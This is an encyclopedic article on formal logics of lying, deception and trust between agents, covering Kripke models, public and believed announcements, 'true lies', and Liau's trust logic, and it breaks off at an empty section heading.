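# Formal logics of trust, lies and deception between agents

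## Belief, announcements and lies in possible-worlds models

Formal logics of trust, lies and deception are mathematical systems for working out what each agent in a group believes after one of them says something. Agents can be people, players in a game or computer programs. The statement may be false, the speaker may be insincere, and the listeners may or may not trust the speaker. Such a system has a formal language for describing beliefs (including beliefs about other agents' beliefs), a structure that specifies who believes what, and a rule for updating that structure after a statement.

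The field grew out of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, which Jaakko Hintikka founded with his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, date its spread into artificial intelligence and game theory to the late 1970s. Hintikka's logic describes what agents know at one moment. Dynamic epistemic logic, which began at the end of the 1980s, describes how their knowledge changes. It treats an announcement, or any other action that carries information, as an operation on the whole possible-worlds model. Its earliest version covered only true statements by speakers who know them to be true.

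### A coin in a closed box

A coin lies tails up in a closed box. Agent a has looked inside. Agent b has not, but b knows that a has looked.

Logicians represent such a situation with a Kripke model. It has a set of possible worlds, a record of which basic facts are true in each world, and arrows between worlds for every agent. An arrow for agent i from world w to world v means that i would consider v possible if w were the actual world. The coin example needs two worlds. The coin lies tails up in t, which is the actual world, and heads up in h. Since a has looked, a's arrows run only from t to t and from h to h. Agent b cannot tell the worlds apart, so b's arrows run from each world to both.

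The formula B_i φ, "agent i believes φ", is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world that i's arrows reach from there. From t, a's only arrow leads back to t, where the coin lies tails up, so B_a tails is true at t. Agent b's arrows lead from t to both t and h. Tails is false at h, so B_b tails is false at t. B_b heads is also false there, because heads is false at t, so b has no opinion about which side is up.

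Nested beliefs need no further machinery. For example, "b believes that a believes tails or a believes heads" is written B_b(B_a tails ∨ B_a heads). Since a believes tails at t and heads at h, the formula in brackets is true at both worlds b considers possible, so b believes it. But B_b B_a tails is false, because a believes heads at h. So b is sure that a has the answer but unsure what it is. This matches the story, and it makes b a worthwhile target for a lie.

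The model does not represent why the agents believe what they do. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, who also use the example of a coin in a box, acknowledge that the representation omits an agent's reasons, past experience and emotions. The model also treats agents as ideal reasoners. An agent who believes φ and that φ implies ψ automatically believes ψ, however long the chain of deduction. These agents therefore always notice when a new claim contradicts an old one, whereas real listeners sometimes do not, and many lies go undetected for that reason.

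### Knowledge, belief and common belief

Conditions on the arrows correspond to principles about belief. Five of them matter here:

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on agent i's arrows | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_i(φ → ψ) → (B_i φ → B_i ψ) | none | i believes the consequences of i's beliefs |
| T | B_i φ → φ | every world has an arrow to itself | what i believes is true |
| D | B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬φ | at least one arrow leaves every world | i's beliefs are consistent |
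| 4 | B_i φ → B_i B_i φ | where two arrows in a row lead, a single arrow leads too | i knows what i believes |
| 5 | ¬B_i φ → B_i ¬B_i φ | if arrows lead from w to v and to u, an arrow leads from v to u | i knows what i does not believe |

S5, the usual logic of knowledge, has K, T, 4 and 5. Its arrows divide the worlds into groups, so that the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same group, and the actual world always belongs to the group the agent considers possible. S5 is usually written with K_i, "agent i knows", in place of B_i. The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces T with the weaker D, so beliefs must not contradict each other but may be false.

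The original coin model satisfies S5, because nobody in it is wrong about anything. Redrawing b's arrows so that the only ones run from t to h and from h to h gives b a false belief at t, where b believes heads although the coin is tails up. The new arrows satisfy D, 4 and 5 but violate T, because t has no arrow to itself. A listener deceived by a lie also has a false belief, which no S5 model can represent, so logics of lying are built on belief. The speaker must be modelled with belief too, because a liar can be mistaken about the facts.

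A formula φ is common belief among some agents when all of them believe φ, all of them believe that all of them believe φ, and so on without end. Suppose a government moves traffic to the other side of the road, and every driver reads the news alone at home. Each driver believes that the law has changed, but this is not common belief, because no driver knows whether the others have read the news. Each therefore has good reason to hesitate at the wheel. In a Kripke model, φ is common belief if it is true at every world that can be reached from the actual world along one or more arrows, which may belong to different members of the group. With the original arrows, it is common belief between a and b that a knows which way the coin lies, but not that it lies tails up.

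Authors differ on whether to count a path of no arrows. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues count it in *On the Logic of Lying*. This matters for deception because the actual world is then among the reachable worlds, so only truths can be common belief there, and a group cannot share a common false belief in the formal sense. Requiring at least one arrow allows such beliefs.

### Announcements that must be true

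Plaza (1989) introduced the first logic of announcements in *Logics of public communications*. It models a statement made in a conference room with every agent present. A public announcement of α deletes every world where α was false, along with the arrows to and from that world. Plaza's formula α + β is true at a world when α is true there and β is true there after the deletion. Later authors mostly write [!α]β, which means that if α is true, then β is true after the announcement of α.

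When a particular agent announces α, the update deletes every world where the speaker does not know α, because Plaza considers "only honest communications". Suppose a says "tails". Agent a knows tails at t but not at h, so h is deleted. One world remains, with an arrow to itself for each agent, and it becomes common belief that the coin lies tails up. Agent b cannot announce "tails", even though the statement would be true, because b does not know it at either world.

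Now suppose a tries to say "heads" when the actual world is t. Agent a knows heads only at h, so the deletion would remove t and keep h. Plaza's definition excludes this by making "heads + β" false at t for every β, even a tautology. In the later notation, [!heads]β is true at t for every β, even a contradiction, because its condition fails. Neither version describes b's state of mind afterwards. In this logic the announcement does not occur, so b does not hear the lie and reject it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues find the same problem with the same two-world model, which they motivate with a court that questions an alibi witness. Everyone takes the witness to know the answer, and nobody can check it. Modelling the witness's lie as a truthful announcement produces a model without the actual world.

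A true announcement can make itself false. If a says to b, "It is tails, and you don't know it", the sentence is true at t and false at h. The announcement deletes h, so b now knows that the coin lies tails up and the sentence is false, although a was honest. Checking a statement against the situation it produces therefore cannot show whether the speaker lied.

The logic also does not record where information comes from. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss observe that the agents end up in the same state whether they open the box and see heads or hear somebody outside shout that the coin lies heads up. This does not matter for truthful announcements, because every source is perfectly reliable. But trust is an attitude towards a source, so a model that does not distinguish sources has no obvious way to represent it.

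### Events that agents see differently

Public announcements reach everybody in the same way, but most deception depends on people seeing the same event differently. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999; first presented in 1998) introduced a general way to describe this. It represents the action, too, as a kind of Kripke model, called an event model, which has a finite set of events in place of worlds. An arrow for agent i from event e to event f means that when e happens, i considers it possible that f is happening. Each event e has a precondition pre(e), a formula that must be true for e to happen.

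Product update combines a Kripke model with an event model as follows:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that pre(e) is true at w.
- Agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i has an arrow from w to v and an arrow from e to f.
- A basic fact is true at (w, e) exactly when it was true at w.

The rule for arrows assumes that an agent's uncertainty about the situation is independent of its uncertainty about the event, apart from the combinations that preconditions exclude. The simplest case is Plaza's announcement of φ, which is a single event with precondition φ and an arrow to itself for every agent.

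In the earlier coin example, a knows which side is up and b does not. While a is not paying attention, someone outside the model truthfully whispers to b that the coin lies tails up. Agent a suspects nothing, and b is aware of that. Two events are enough to model this. Event e is the whisper, with precondition tails, and event n is "nothing happens", with a precondition that is always true. Agent b recognises the whisper, so b's arrow from e leads to e. Agent a thinks nothing is happening, so a's arrow from e leads to n. Both agents' arrows from n lead to n.

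Two worlds and two events give four pairs. The pair (h, e) drops out, because its precondition, tails, is false at h. Three worlds remain, and (t, e) is the actual one. From there a's arrow must combine a step from t to t with a step from e to n, so it leads to (t, n). Agent b's arrows must combine a step from t to t or h with a step from e to e. The second combination would end in (h, e), which no longer exists, so b's only arrow leads back to (t, e). The remaining arrows follow in the same way:

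| World | Coin | Worlds a considers possible | Worlds b considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, e), actual | tails | (t, n) | (t, e) |
| (t, n) | tails | (t, n) | (t, n), (h, n) |
| (h, n) | heads | (h, n) | (t, n), (h, n) |

At the actual world b now believes tails. Agent a still believes that b has no idea, since b considers both faces possible at (t, n), and b believes that a believes this. Agent a's belief is now false, although nobody has said anything untrue. The actual world has no arrow to itself for a, so the model no longer satisfies S5, though it does satisfy KD45. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss tell a similar story and invite readers to draw the final model by hand, which they describe as far from straightforward even for two agents. Product update provides a way to calculate the model.

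Baltag, Moss and Solecki list lying and being lied to among the actions that event models can represent. In a model of a lie, the listener's arrow leads from the lie to a truthful announcement, which is the event the listener wrongly believes is taking place.

### Computing beliefs before the event

Drawing the new model is one way to find out what agents will believe. The other is to calculate it from what they believe now, and reduction axioms make this possible. For a truthful public announcement the important one is

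[!φ]B_i ψ ↔ (φ → B_i [!φ]ψ).

From left to right, the axiom moves the announcement inside the belief, where it applies to the shorter formula ψ. Similar axioms move it inside "and" and "not", and when it reaches a basic fact p it disappears, because [!φ]p is equivalent to φ → p. For example, the axiom turns [!tails]B_b tails, "after the announcement of tails, b believes tails", into tails → B_b [!tails]tails. The part inside the belief then becomes tails → tails, which b believes because b believes every tautology. This shows, without drawing a model, that the whole formula is true in every model. Plaza proved that this procedure translates every formula with announcements into an equivalent formula of plain epistemic logic. The logic with announcements therefore also has a complete set of axioms and a method for deciding which formulas are valid.

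For event models, the axiom covers every event the agent considers possible. Agent i believes φ after event e if and only if, provided pre(e) holds, i already believes that φ will hold after each event f that i's arrows reach from e. From the whisper, a's arrow leads only to n, which changes nothing, so a believes exactly the same things after the whisper as before. Baltag, Moss and Solecki prove that once the language can express common knowledge, adding announcements lets it express things it otherwise couldn't. Formulas with announcements then can't all be translated into formulas without them, and the proof system needs an extra rule of inference.

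Plaza's axioms also carry an assumption that is easy to miss. Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, in *Some Truths Are Best Left Unsaid*, add them to a logic in which beliefs only have to be consistent, and find that axiom T becomes provable. The argument takes three steps:

1. If beliefs are always consistent, then i does not believe a contradiction after any announcement, and in particular not after the truthful announcement of ¬φ.
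2. The reduction axioms turn this statement into ¬φ → ¬B_i φ.
3. Turned round, that is B_i φ → φ: whatever i believes is true.

In the coin example, suppose b wrongly believes heads, with arrows only to h, and somebody truthfully announces tails. The update deletes h, the only world b considered possible. With no arrows left, b "believes" every formula, since there is no world at which any of them could fail. A true announcement that should have corrected b's false belief has instead made b's beliefs inconsistent. Son (2024), in *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA*, notes that this problem affects every approach that relies on product update. Balbiani and colleagues respond by allowing an announcement only when the model after it still meets the conditions of the logic. This keeps b's beliefs consistent, but it also prevents anyone from announcing the truth to b.

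### What counts as a lie

Logicians have mostly taken their definition of lying from philosophy, where the standard account goes back to Augustine. In *On Lying* (around AD 395), he writes that the liar has one thing in mind and utters another, so that "the heart of him who lies is said to be double". Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. Someone who says something false in good faith is not lying, while someone who says something true but believes it false may well be. Augustine identifies the liar's fault as the desire to deceive.

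Augustine asks whether a liar must want to deceive. In his example, there are robbers on a road, and a traveller disbelieves whatever a certain man says. If the man wishes the traveller well, he says that the road is clear, and the traveller stays away. If he wishes the traveller harm, he says truthfully that there are robbers, and the traveller sets out. Only the well-wisher lies if lying means the will to say something false, and only the other man lies if it means the will to deceive. If either is enough, both men lie, and if both are necessary, neither man does. Augustine writes that nobody doubts that a willing falsehood told in order to deceive is a lie, but he leaves open whether only this is a lie.

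The modern form of the traditional definition covers only the undisputed case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling somebody else something that the speaker believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this definition. Some think it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement, so b would be lying by telling a newcomer "it's heads" without having looked. Others deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who denies cheating to a dean, knowing that the dean knows the truth. The student only wants to avoid confessing, because the dean punishes nobody without a confession. Fallis (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, allows that such critics may be right, but notes that the standard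 definition might still capture the kind of lie that mainly interests philosophers.

The traditional definition is useful to logicians because they can model its parts separately. Suppose a has seen tails but tells b "heads". The speaker's belief is B_a tails, which one can check at the actual world before a speaks. The statement is an event with the content heads. If b is deceived, the effect is that B_b heads is true in the updated model.

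A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but if b ends up with no false belief, a has only tried to deceive b. A person can also deceive without lying, by saying something true but misleading, or without saying anything, as when someone unmarried wears a wedding ring. It is debatable whether the whisperer deceived a, because the whisper didn't change a's beliefs about b but made one of them false. On the traditional definition, the deceiver must intentionally cause the false belief, while the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also count allowing a false belief to continue.

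Conversely, a lie can leave the listener with a true belief. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is convinced that the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, even though what the interrogators came to believe was true.

The models do not represent intention, because their arrows show only what agents consider possible and not what they want. Baltag, Moss and Solecki explicitly disregard the intentional aspects of actions. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues accept Augustine's definition, including intention, and suggest a second set of arrows for each agent's preferences, but they leave those arrows out of their analysis of lying. They also mostly leave out the speaker, treating the liar as an outside observer whose beliefs are correct. This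 reduces "the speaker believes that p is false" to "p is false", so Sartre's prisoner counts as telling the truth.

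## Public announcements that may be false (from 1997)

When somebody announces a falsehood, Plaza's update deletes the actual world. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld (1996), in *Reasoning about Information Change*, avoid this with an update that keeps every world and deletes arrows between worlds instead. They wanted to show that ideas from the semantics of natural language could help to analyse communication in distributed systems, such as networks of computers, and were not working on lies. Later authors date the paper to 1997, when it appeared in a journal.

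### Deleting arrows instead of worlds

When someone publicly announces φ, the update deletes every arrow that leads to a world where φ was false. It does this for all agents and leaves the basic facts alone. If M is the model before the announcement and M|φ the model after it, the definition has two clauses:

- Agent i has an arrow from w to v in M|φ exactly when i had that arrow in M and φ was true at v in M.
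- [φ]ψ is true at w in M exactly when ψ is true at w in M|φ.

Neither clause requires φ to be true at w, so [φ]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ", whether or not the announcement was true. Plaza's formula for truthful announcements, [!φ]ψ, has an exclamation mark to distinguish it.

Suppose that b is the only listener, the coin lies tails up, and a voice from outside the room calls "heads". Before the announcement, b has arrows from both worlds to both worlds. The announcement deletes the two arrows into t and leaves the arrows from t to h and from h to h. World t is still the actual world, but b now believes heads. Arrow deletion has therefore produced the KD45 model of a false belief from the previous section.

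If the voice calls "tails" instead, the arrows into h disappear, and b's only arrow from t leads back to t. World h stays in the model, but no path leads there from t, so it has no effect on what b believes. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) point out in *True Lies* that after any true announcement, no formula can distinguish the result of deleting arrows from the result of deleting worlds, so the new update agrees with Plaza's wherever Plaza's applies.

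*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) explains why deleting worlds cannot model lies. In a model where nobody is wrong about anything, every world has an arrow to itself. Deleting some worlds leaves these arrows in place at the rest, so nobody can acquire a false belief. A successful lie must leave the listener at a world without an arrow to itself.

The update has its own reduction axiom for belief:

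[φ]B_i ψ ↔ B_i(φ → [φ]ψ).

Agent i believes ψ after φ is announced if and only if i already believes that, if φ is true, ψ will hold after the announcement. Plaza's axiom also has φ outside the belief, as a condition on the actual world. Here φ occurs only inside the belief, so only i's view of φ matters. For the lie about the coin, the axiom turns [heads]B_b heads into B_b(heads → [heads]heads). The announcement does not change the coin, so [heads]heads is equivalent to heads, and the formula reduces to B_b(heads → heads), which is true in every model. Agent b therefore believes heads after the announcement, whatever the coin shows and whatever b believed before.

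This operation is usually called "believed announcement", which is slightly misleading. Suppose the voice says, "It is heads, and b doesn't believe it." The sentence is true at h and false at t, so the update again deletes the two arrows into t, and b comes to believe heads. But that makes the sentence false at h, the only world b still considers possible, so b has accepted the statement without ending up believing it. Gerbrandy (1999), in *Bisimulations on Planet Kripke*, makes the general point that learning a sentence does not always lead to believing it, and uses it to explain some puzzling features of communication.

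### A logic of lying without a liar

In 2012 van Ditmarsch and colleagues turned arrow deletion into a logic of lying by splitting the announcement in two. They write [!φ] for a truthful announcement of φ and [¡φ] for the lie that φ. As an event model, the combination has one event in which φ is true and one in which φ is false. All the listeners' arrows lead to the event in which φ is true, so they take every announcement for a truthful one. Each kind of announcement has its own axiom for belief:

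- Truthful announcement: [!φ]B_i ψ ↔ (φ → B_i [!φ]ψ)
- Lie: [¡φ]B_i ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_i [!φ]ψ)

The axiom for truthful announcements is Plaza's. The axiom for lies requires φ to be false instead of true, because in this logic only a falsehood can be a lie. Both axioms contain B_i [!φ]ψ, with the truthful announcement inside the belief, because a person who hears a lie works out its consequences as if it were true. What i ends up believing therefore cannot depend on whether i heard the truth or a lie. By a further axiom, ψ holds after a believed announcement exactly when it holds after both the truthful announcement and the lie. This combination is provably equivalent to Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's update.

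As in Plaza's logic, the axioms translate every formula with announcements into one without them, so the new operators do not make the language more expressive. But they describe a new kind of change, from a model of knowledge to a model in which some beliefs are false.

The speaker is an outside observer whose beliefs count as the truth, so an honest mistake and a lie are the same event, the announcement of a falsehood. Bluffing is impossible because it requires a speaker with no opinion on the matter, and this speaker always has one. The simplification also leaves out most of what trust involves, since b cannot form beliefs about the speaker's state of mind, or believe one outside speaker and doubt another.

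A model in which a is the liar has to treat a's arrows separately. If a is in the room when the outside voice calls "heads", deleting arrows removes a's only arrow from t, even though a has seen the coin. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues sketch an event model for this case. In the coin example, the lie has the precondition B_a tails, and a recognises it as a lie, while b takes it for a truthful announcement of heads. After the product update, a still believes tails, and b believes heads and also believes that a believes heads. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge that a's role as the speaker is only implicit. The same event model could describe an outside observer who lies about what a believes, because nothing in it identifies the speaker.

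### When the listener already believes the opposite

The main defect of believed announcements appears when the listener already believes the announcement is false. Suppose b has secretly looked into the box and believes tails, so b's only arrow from t leads to t. When the voice calls "heads", the update deletes that arrow because heads is false at t, and b has no arrows left from t. An agent without arrows believes every formula, so b now believes heads, tails and every contradiction.

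The reduction axiom shows exactly when this happens. Writing ⊥ for a contradiction and putting it in place of ψ gives

[φ]B_i ⊥ ↔ B_i(φ → [φ]⊥).

No announcement can make a contradiction true, so [φ]⊥ is itself equivalent to ⊥. And "φ implies a contradiction" is another way of saying ¬φ. Therefore

[φ]B_i ⊥ ↔ B_i ¬φ.

A listener's beliefs collapse exactly when the listener already believed that the announced formula was false, whether or not it really is. For example, if b believes the lie "heads" and later hears a true announcement of tails, b's beliefs collapse. Collapsed beliefs cannot recover within this logic, because announcements only delete arrows.

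Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, who prove this equivalence, see it as vindicating Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1967 that consistent lying destroys "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world". The two cases match only loosely, because Arendt was describing cynics who refuse to believe anything, however well established, whereas b now believes everything. But neither the cynics nor b can tell truth from falsehood.

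An announcement can remove all of a listener's arrows, so axiom D, which requires beliefs to be consistent, may fail afterwards even if it held before. The logic is meant for agents with false but consistent beliefs, but it cannot guarantee that their beliefs stay consistent. The completeness proof therefore covers Kripke models in general, not KD45 models.

People don't react to contradictory statements in this way. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, give the example of Coup, a game in which players may lie about their cards and may challenge each other to show them. Someone who hears another player claim a card and then deny having it naturally concludes that the other player is lying, and can settle the matter with a challenge. The outside-observer logic can't express this conclusion because it has no speaker.

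Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch explore a repair that changes the underlying logic to a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. For the coin, this adds a third world where "heads" is both true and false. Arrows to this world remain after an announcement of heads and after an announcement of tails. After hearing both, b believes heads and believes not-heads, but does not believe every formula.

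Getting b out of this state is harder. If someone announces that the coin is heads and not also tails, the update deletes b's last arrow and the collapse returns. The paper suggests ranking the worlds by plausibility instead, and leaves a full analysis of Coup for later. Other logicians model a sceptical listener, who ignores a statement that contradicts earlier beliefs, or a revising listener, who gives up some of those beliefs.

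### Lies in a game whose rules everyone knows

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues consider listeners who believe nothing as well as listeners who believe everything. They simplify the game of Liar's Dice to a single coin. Both players stake one euro. Player a tosses the coin, looks at it without showing b, and says "heads" or "tails". If a says "tails", a loses the euro. If a says "heads", a adds a second euro, and b can either pass, losing one euro, or add a second euro and challenge. After a challenge, a wins two euros if the coin shows heads and loses two if it shows tails.

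With best play, a always says "heads" when the coin shows heads, and also says it one time in three when the coin shows tails. Player b passes one time in three. On average a wins a third of a euro per round. The paper gives a's average winnings from being honest against the same opponent as only a sixth of a euro, but its payoff table gives a third in that case too. Lying helps a by stopping b from passing every time. If a were always honest, b could do that and bring a's average winnings down to zero.

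In the logical analysis of the game, a's statement does not change b's beliefs. Player b knows that a may be lying and still considers both sides of the coin possible, so a deceives nobody. This analysis is admittedly too crude, because a rational player would judge how probable the claim is. With best play, a says "heads" in two thirds of all rounds, and the statement is true in three quarters of those. Hearing it should therefore raise b's probability of heads from one half to three quarters, which neither fully believing the claim nor ignoring it would do.

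Mousavi and Varshosaz use a similar game in *Telling Lies in Process Algebra* to study when credulous agents keep consistent beliefs. Process algebra is a notation for describing step by step how programs run and exchange messages. In their version, every action comes with a function that determines how it looks to each agent. A toss of tails might look like tails to a, look like heads to b and go unnoticed by a third agent. The agents know the protocol, that is, every course the interaction can take. They take their observations at face value and consider possible the runs of the protocol in which what they observed really happened.

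In one variant of the game, a always reports heads truthfully but may report tails as heads. Suppose that a reports tails as heads, and b challenges and wins. Agent b has then observed heads, a challenge and a win for b. Since b can't win a challenge when the coin shows heads, no possible run fits these observations. Agent b's beliefs collapse as before, but here the collapse is useful because it marks the point at which b detects the lie.

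Mousavi and Varshosaz prove that the agents' beliefs satisfy the KD45 conditions if a protocol meets two requirements:

- **Semantic consistency:** whatever happens, every agent can find at least one possible run that fits what the agent has observed.
- **Syntactic consistency:** the protocol satisfies seven constraints on how actions may appear, which mostly restrict telling an agent different lies about the same action, or lies about lies.

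Semantic consistency is axiom D restated for runs, so it excludes any protocol in which an agent can catch a liar in the way b does. The authors found the seven constraints by noting what they needed to complete a proof with more than 50 cases. They also give a simpler rule that implies all seven. Its main part is that if some action can look like heads to b, then a real toss of heads must always look like heads to b.

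The constraints are demanding. One forbids telling an agent the truth about an action at one point in the protocol and lying about it at another. The game breaks this constraint, because agent a sometimes admits to tails and sometimes calls it heads. So the theorem does not cover liars who sometimes tell the truth about the same thing, as most do. It identifies protocols in which credulous agents are safe from contradiction, but gives no rule for what agent b should believe after catching a lie.

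### Lies that become true

With truthful announcements, a true sentence can become false because someone announces it, as with "It is tails, and you don't know it". With believed announcements, a false sentence can also become true because someone announces it. Ågotnes and colleagues call a formula a true lie if it becomes true whenever someone announces it while it is false, that is, if ¬φ → [φ]φ is valid. They concede that this differs from the traditional idea of a lie, since it leaves out the speaker's belief and the intention to deceive.

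Their main example is "p, or a believes p", where p is false and a is uncertain about it. In the coin story b is the uncertain agent, so the sentence becomes "The coin lies heads up, or b believes that it does", written heads ∨ B_b heads. It can be checked in three steps:

1. Before the announcement, the sentence is false at t, because the coin lies tails up and b is undecided. At h it is true, because the coin lies heads up there.
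2. The announcement deletes b's arrows into t and leaves the arrows into h.
3. At t the coin still lies tails up, but b now believes heads. The second half of the sentence is true, and therefore so is the whole.

Announcing the sentence has made it true by deceiving b about its first half. This works for any listener who satisfies axioms 4 and 5. If the sentence is false, the listener does not believe p. By axiom 5 the listener is aware of this, so "the listener believes p" is false at every world the listener considers possible. At those worlds, the sentence can be true only if p is true. After the announcement, only worlds where p is true are left, so the listener believes p.

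If the listener considered no p-worlds possible before the announcement, the listener ends up believing everything, including p. To exclude such cases, an announcement is called believable if every listener considers it possible that it is true. "B_b heads" on its own is a true lie only because b ends up believing everything. An undecided b is certain of not believing heads, so the announcement is not believable.

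Introspection is essential here, because Ågotnes and colleagues prove that if the arrows need not satisfy any conditions, the only true lies are formulas that can never be false. At a world without arrows, there are no arrows for an announcement to delete, so a sentence that is false there stays false. A true lie must therefore already be true at every such world. Announcing it then also deletes nothing at worlds whose arrows lead only to worlds without arrows, so it must be true at those as well. The proof extends this argument to all models.

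True lies are one of four categories, which differ in the truth of the sentence before and after its announcement:

| Category | Before | After | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful formula | true | true | φ → [φ]φ | "It is heads" |
| Self-refuting formula | true | false | φ → [φ]¬φ | "It is heads, and b doesn't believe it" |
| True lie | false | true | ¬φ → [φ]φ | "It is heads, or b believes it is" |
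| Impossible lie | false | false | ¬φ → [φ]¬φ | "It is heads" |

"It is heads" appears twice because its truth value never changes, whether the coin shows heads or tails. "It is heads, or b believes it is" is also successful because, if it is true before an announcement, it remains true afterward.

The authors once conjectured that every true lie is successful, but later found a counterexample. Leaving aside a clause about inconsistent beliefs, the counterexample amounts to "Either it is heads and b is uncertain, or it is tails and b wrongly believes heads." If the coin is tails up and b is uncertain, this sentence is false, but announcing it makes b believe heads, which makes it true. If the coin is heads up and b is uncertain, the sentence is true, but announcing it ends b's uncertainty, which makes it false.

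For a single listener, Ågotnes and colleagues give a test that identifies the believable true lies from the form of the sentence alone. They have no such test for several listeners.

### Repeating an announcement

Calling "heads" a second time does not change b's beliefs further. But some sentences keep changing between true and false with repeated announcement. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that for any infinite sequence of "true" and "false", there is a model and a sentence whose truth value follows that sequence as it is announced again and again.

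The construction starts from a world with infinitely many branches, one of each length. Each announcement deletes the arrows into the last world of every branch, which shortens every branch by one step. The announced sentence describes the last world of whichever branch is one step long at that moment. Since this is a different branch each time, one can choose the facts in advance to produce any sequence of truth values. A more elaborate version with two agents gives the same result and keeps both agents' beliefs consistent.

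These sequences depend on a specially built model. Far fewer patterns are possible for a sentence that must behave the same way in every model. For example, no sentence that can be false follows the rule that, whenever it is false, it stays false after one announcement and becomes true after the next. It would still be false after the first announcement, so by the same rule the second would have to both leave it false and make it true, which is impossible. Ågotnes and colleagues have conjectured which patterns can occur, but have not proved the conjecture.

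True announcements can also have endless effects when repeated. In the puzzle of the muddy children, every child can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if he or she is muddy. Each time nobody steps forward, the number of children commonly known to be muddy rises by one. If infinitely many children are muddy, the statement that this number is even alternates between false and true for ever.

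### Pang Juan and the tree

*True Lies* begins with a story from ancient China. Pang Juan, a general of the state of Wei, was at war with Qi, whose army Sun Bin led. According to folklore, Sun Bin carved "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree at the site of the Qi ambush. When Pang Juan lit a torch to read it, the Qi troops attacked, and he killed himself under that tree.

Ågotnes and colleagues doubt that the carving, which looks like a perfect true lie, is an announcement in the relevant sense at all. Believed announcements change what people believe, but whether Pang Juan dies is a plain fact. More importantly, he would have died whatever the carving said, even if it had said that he does not die there or that the moon is made of green cheese. A trunk with no writing would have been enough, because the torch gave him away. They can describe an event that both informs Pang Juan and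 makes the sentence true, but the words still play no part in his death.

In their other story, adapted from the folktale of the Butterfly Lovers, the words do matter. Zhu Yingtai and Liang Shanbo would each go to a party if and only if they believed the other was going. Neither plans to go. Their friend Mei privately tells each of them that the other is going. Both statements are false, but the two friends believe them and go. If Mei had told each of them that the other was staying at home, neither would have gone.

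Public announcements cannot represent this case, because each friend hears a different lie and neither knows what the other has heard. Event models represent the private lies, and additional events change the facts, one for each change of mind. In the final model both lies have come true, and each friend expects the other to be surprised to see them.

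## Trust as a link from what is said to what is believed (from 2003)

In the Butterfly Lovers model, both friends believe Mei because their arrows lead to events in which she tells the truth. The model does not represent their trust in her, so it cannot show why they would believe Mei but not a stranger. Liau (2003), in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems*, made trust a separate condition for belief. Liau's logic, BIT, adds two operators to the belief operator B_i:

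- I_ij φ: agent i has received the information φ from agent j.
- T_ij φ: agent i trusts j's judgement on whether φ is true.

Belief obeys KD45, and the central axiom connects the three operators:

(B_i I_ij φ ∧ T_ij φ) → B_i φ.

If i believes that j has told it φ, and i trusts j on φ, then i believes φ. In the coin example, if b believes that a has said "heads" and trusts a on heads, then b believes heads, whether or not the coin lies heads up or a is sincere. The axiom requires only that b believe a said "heads", so b also believes heads if it misheard a. An optional axiom excludes such mistakes by making I_ij φ equivalent to B_i I_ij φ.

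The axiom also implies that if b believes that a has said "heads" but does not believe heads, then b does not trust a on heads. *Inferring Trust* (Dastani, Herzig and colleagues, 2005) uses this to test sources. In its example, an agent wants to know the current interest rate and has found three web services that might provide it. The agent already knows the euro-dollar exchange rate, so it asks each service for that first. If a service gives a rate that contradicts the agent's beliefs, the axiom implies that the agent does not trust the service on that rate.

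In Liau's logic, an agent cannot infer trust from a correct answer, because no basic axiom has trust as its conclusion. To allow this inference, Dastani and colleagues add questions and topics to the language. If a service correctly answers a test question, such as one about the exchange rate, the agent trusts it on the whole topic of financial information, including interest rates. Dastani and colleagues assume that no service gains from seeming trustworthy. Without that assumption the test is weak, since a swindler would give the right exchange rate and then lie about the interest rate.

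Another optional axiom, symmetric trust, requires anyone who trusts j on φ to trust j on ¬φ too. This suits questions to an expert, where the listener does not know the answer in advance, but not the coin version of Liar's Dice. In that game, player a loses a euro by saying "tails", so b has good reason to believe "tails" and much less to believe "heads".

### Trust in a statement but not in its consequences

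If Liau had given trust its own arrows, as belief has, T_ij φ would mean that φ is true at every world that i's trust arrows for j reach. Everything that follows from φ is also true at those worlds, so anyone who trusted j on φ would have to trust j on all of it too.

This is too strong. Suppose b trusts a on heads because a has looked into the box. "Heads" implies "heads, or the favourite will win tomorrow's race". If a says only the longer sentence, a may be thinking of the race, and b may not trust a about horses. With trust arrows, b would still have to believe the longer sentence.

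Liau's logic instead uses neighbourhood semantics. At each world, the model has a list of sets of worlds for each pair of agents, and T_ij φ is true there exactly when the set of all worlds where φ is true is on i's list for j. The list may include one set and omit a larger set that contains it, so b can trust a on "heads" but not on the sentence about the race. Logically equivalent statements are true at the same worlds, so b must trust a on both or on neither.

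Information does have ordinary arrows, so receiving a statement counts as receiving its consequences. If a says "It is heads, and it will rain", and b trusts a about the coin but not about the weather, b believes only that it is heads. The information arrows also satisfy axiom D, so no source provides contradictory information. The logic therefore cannot represent a player of Coup who claims a card and then denies having it.

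### Six ways to trust a speaker

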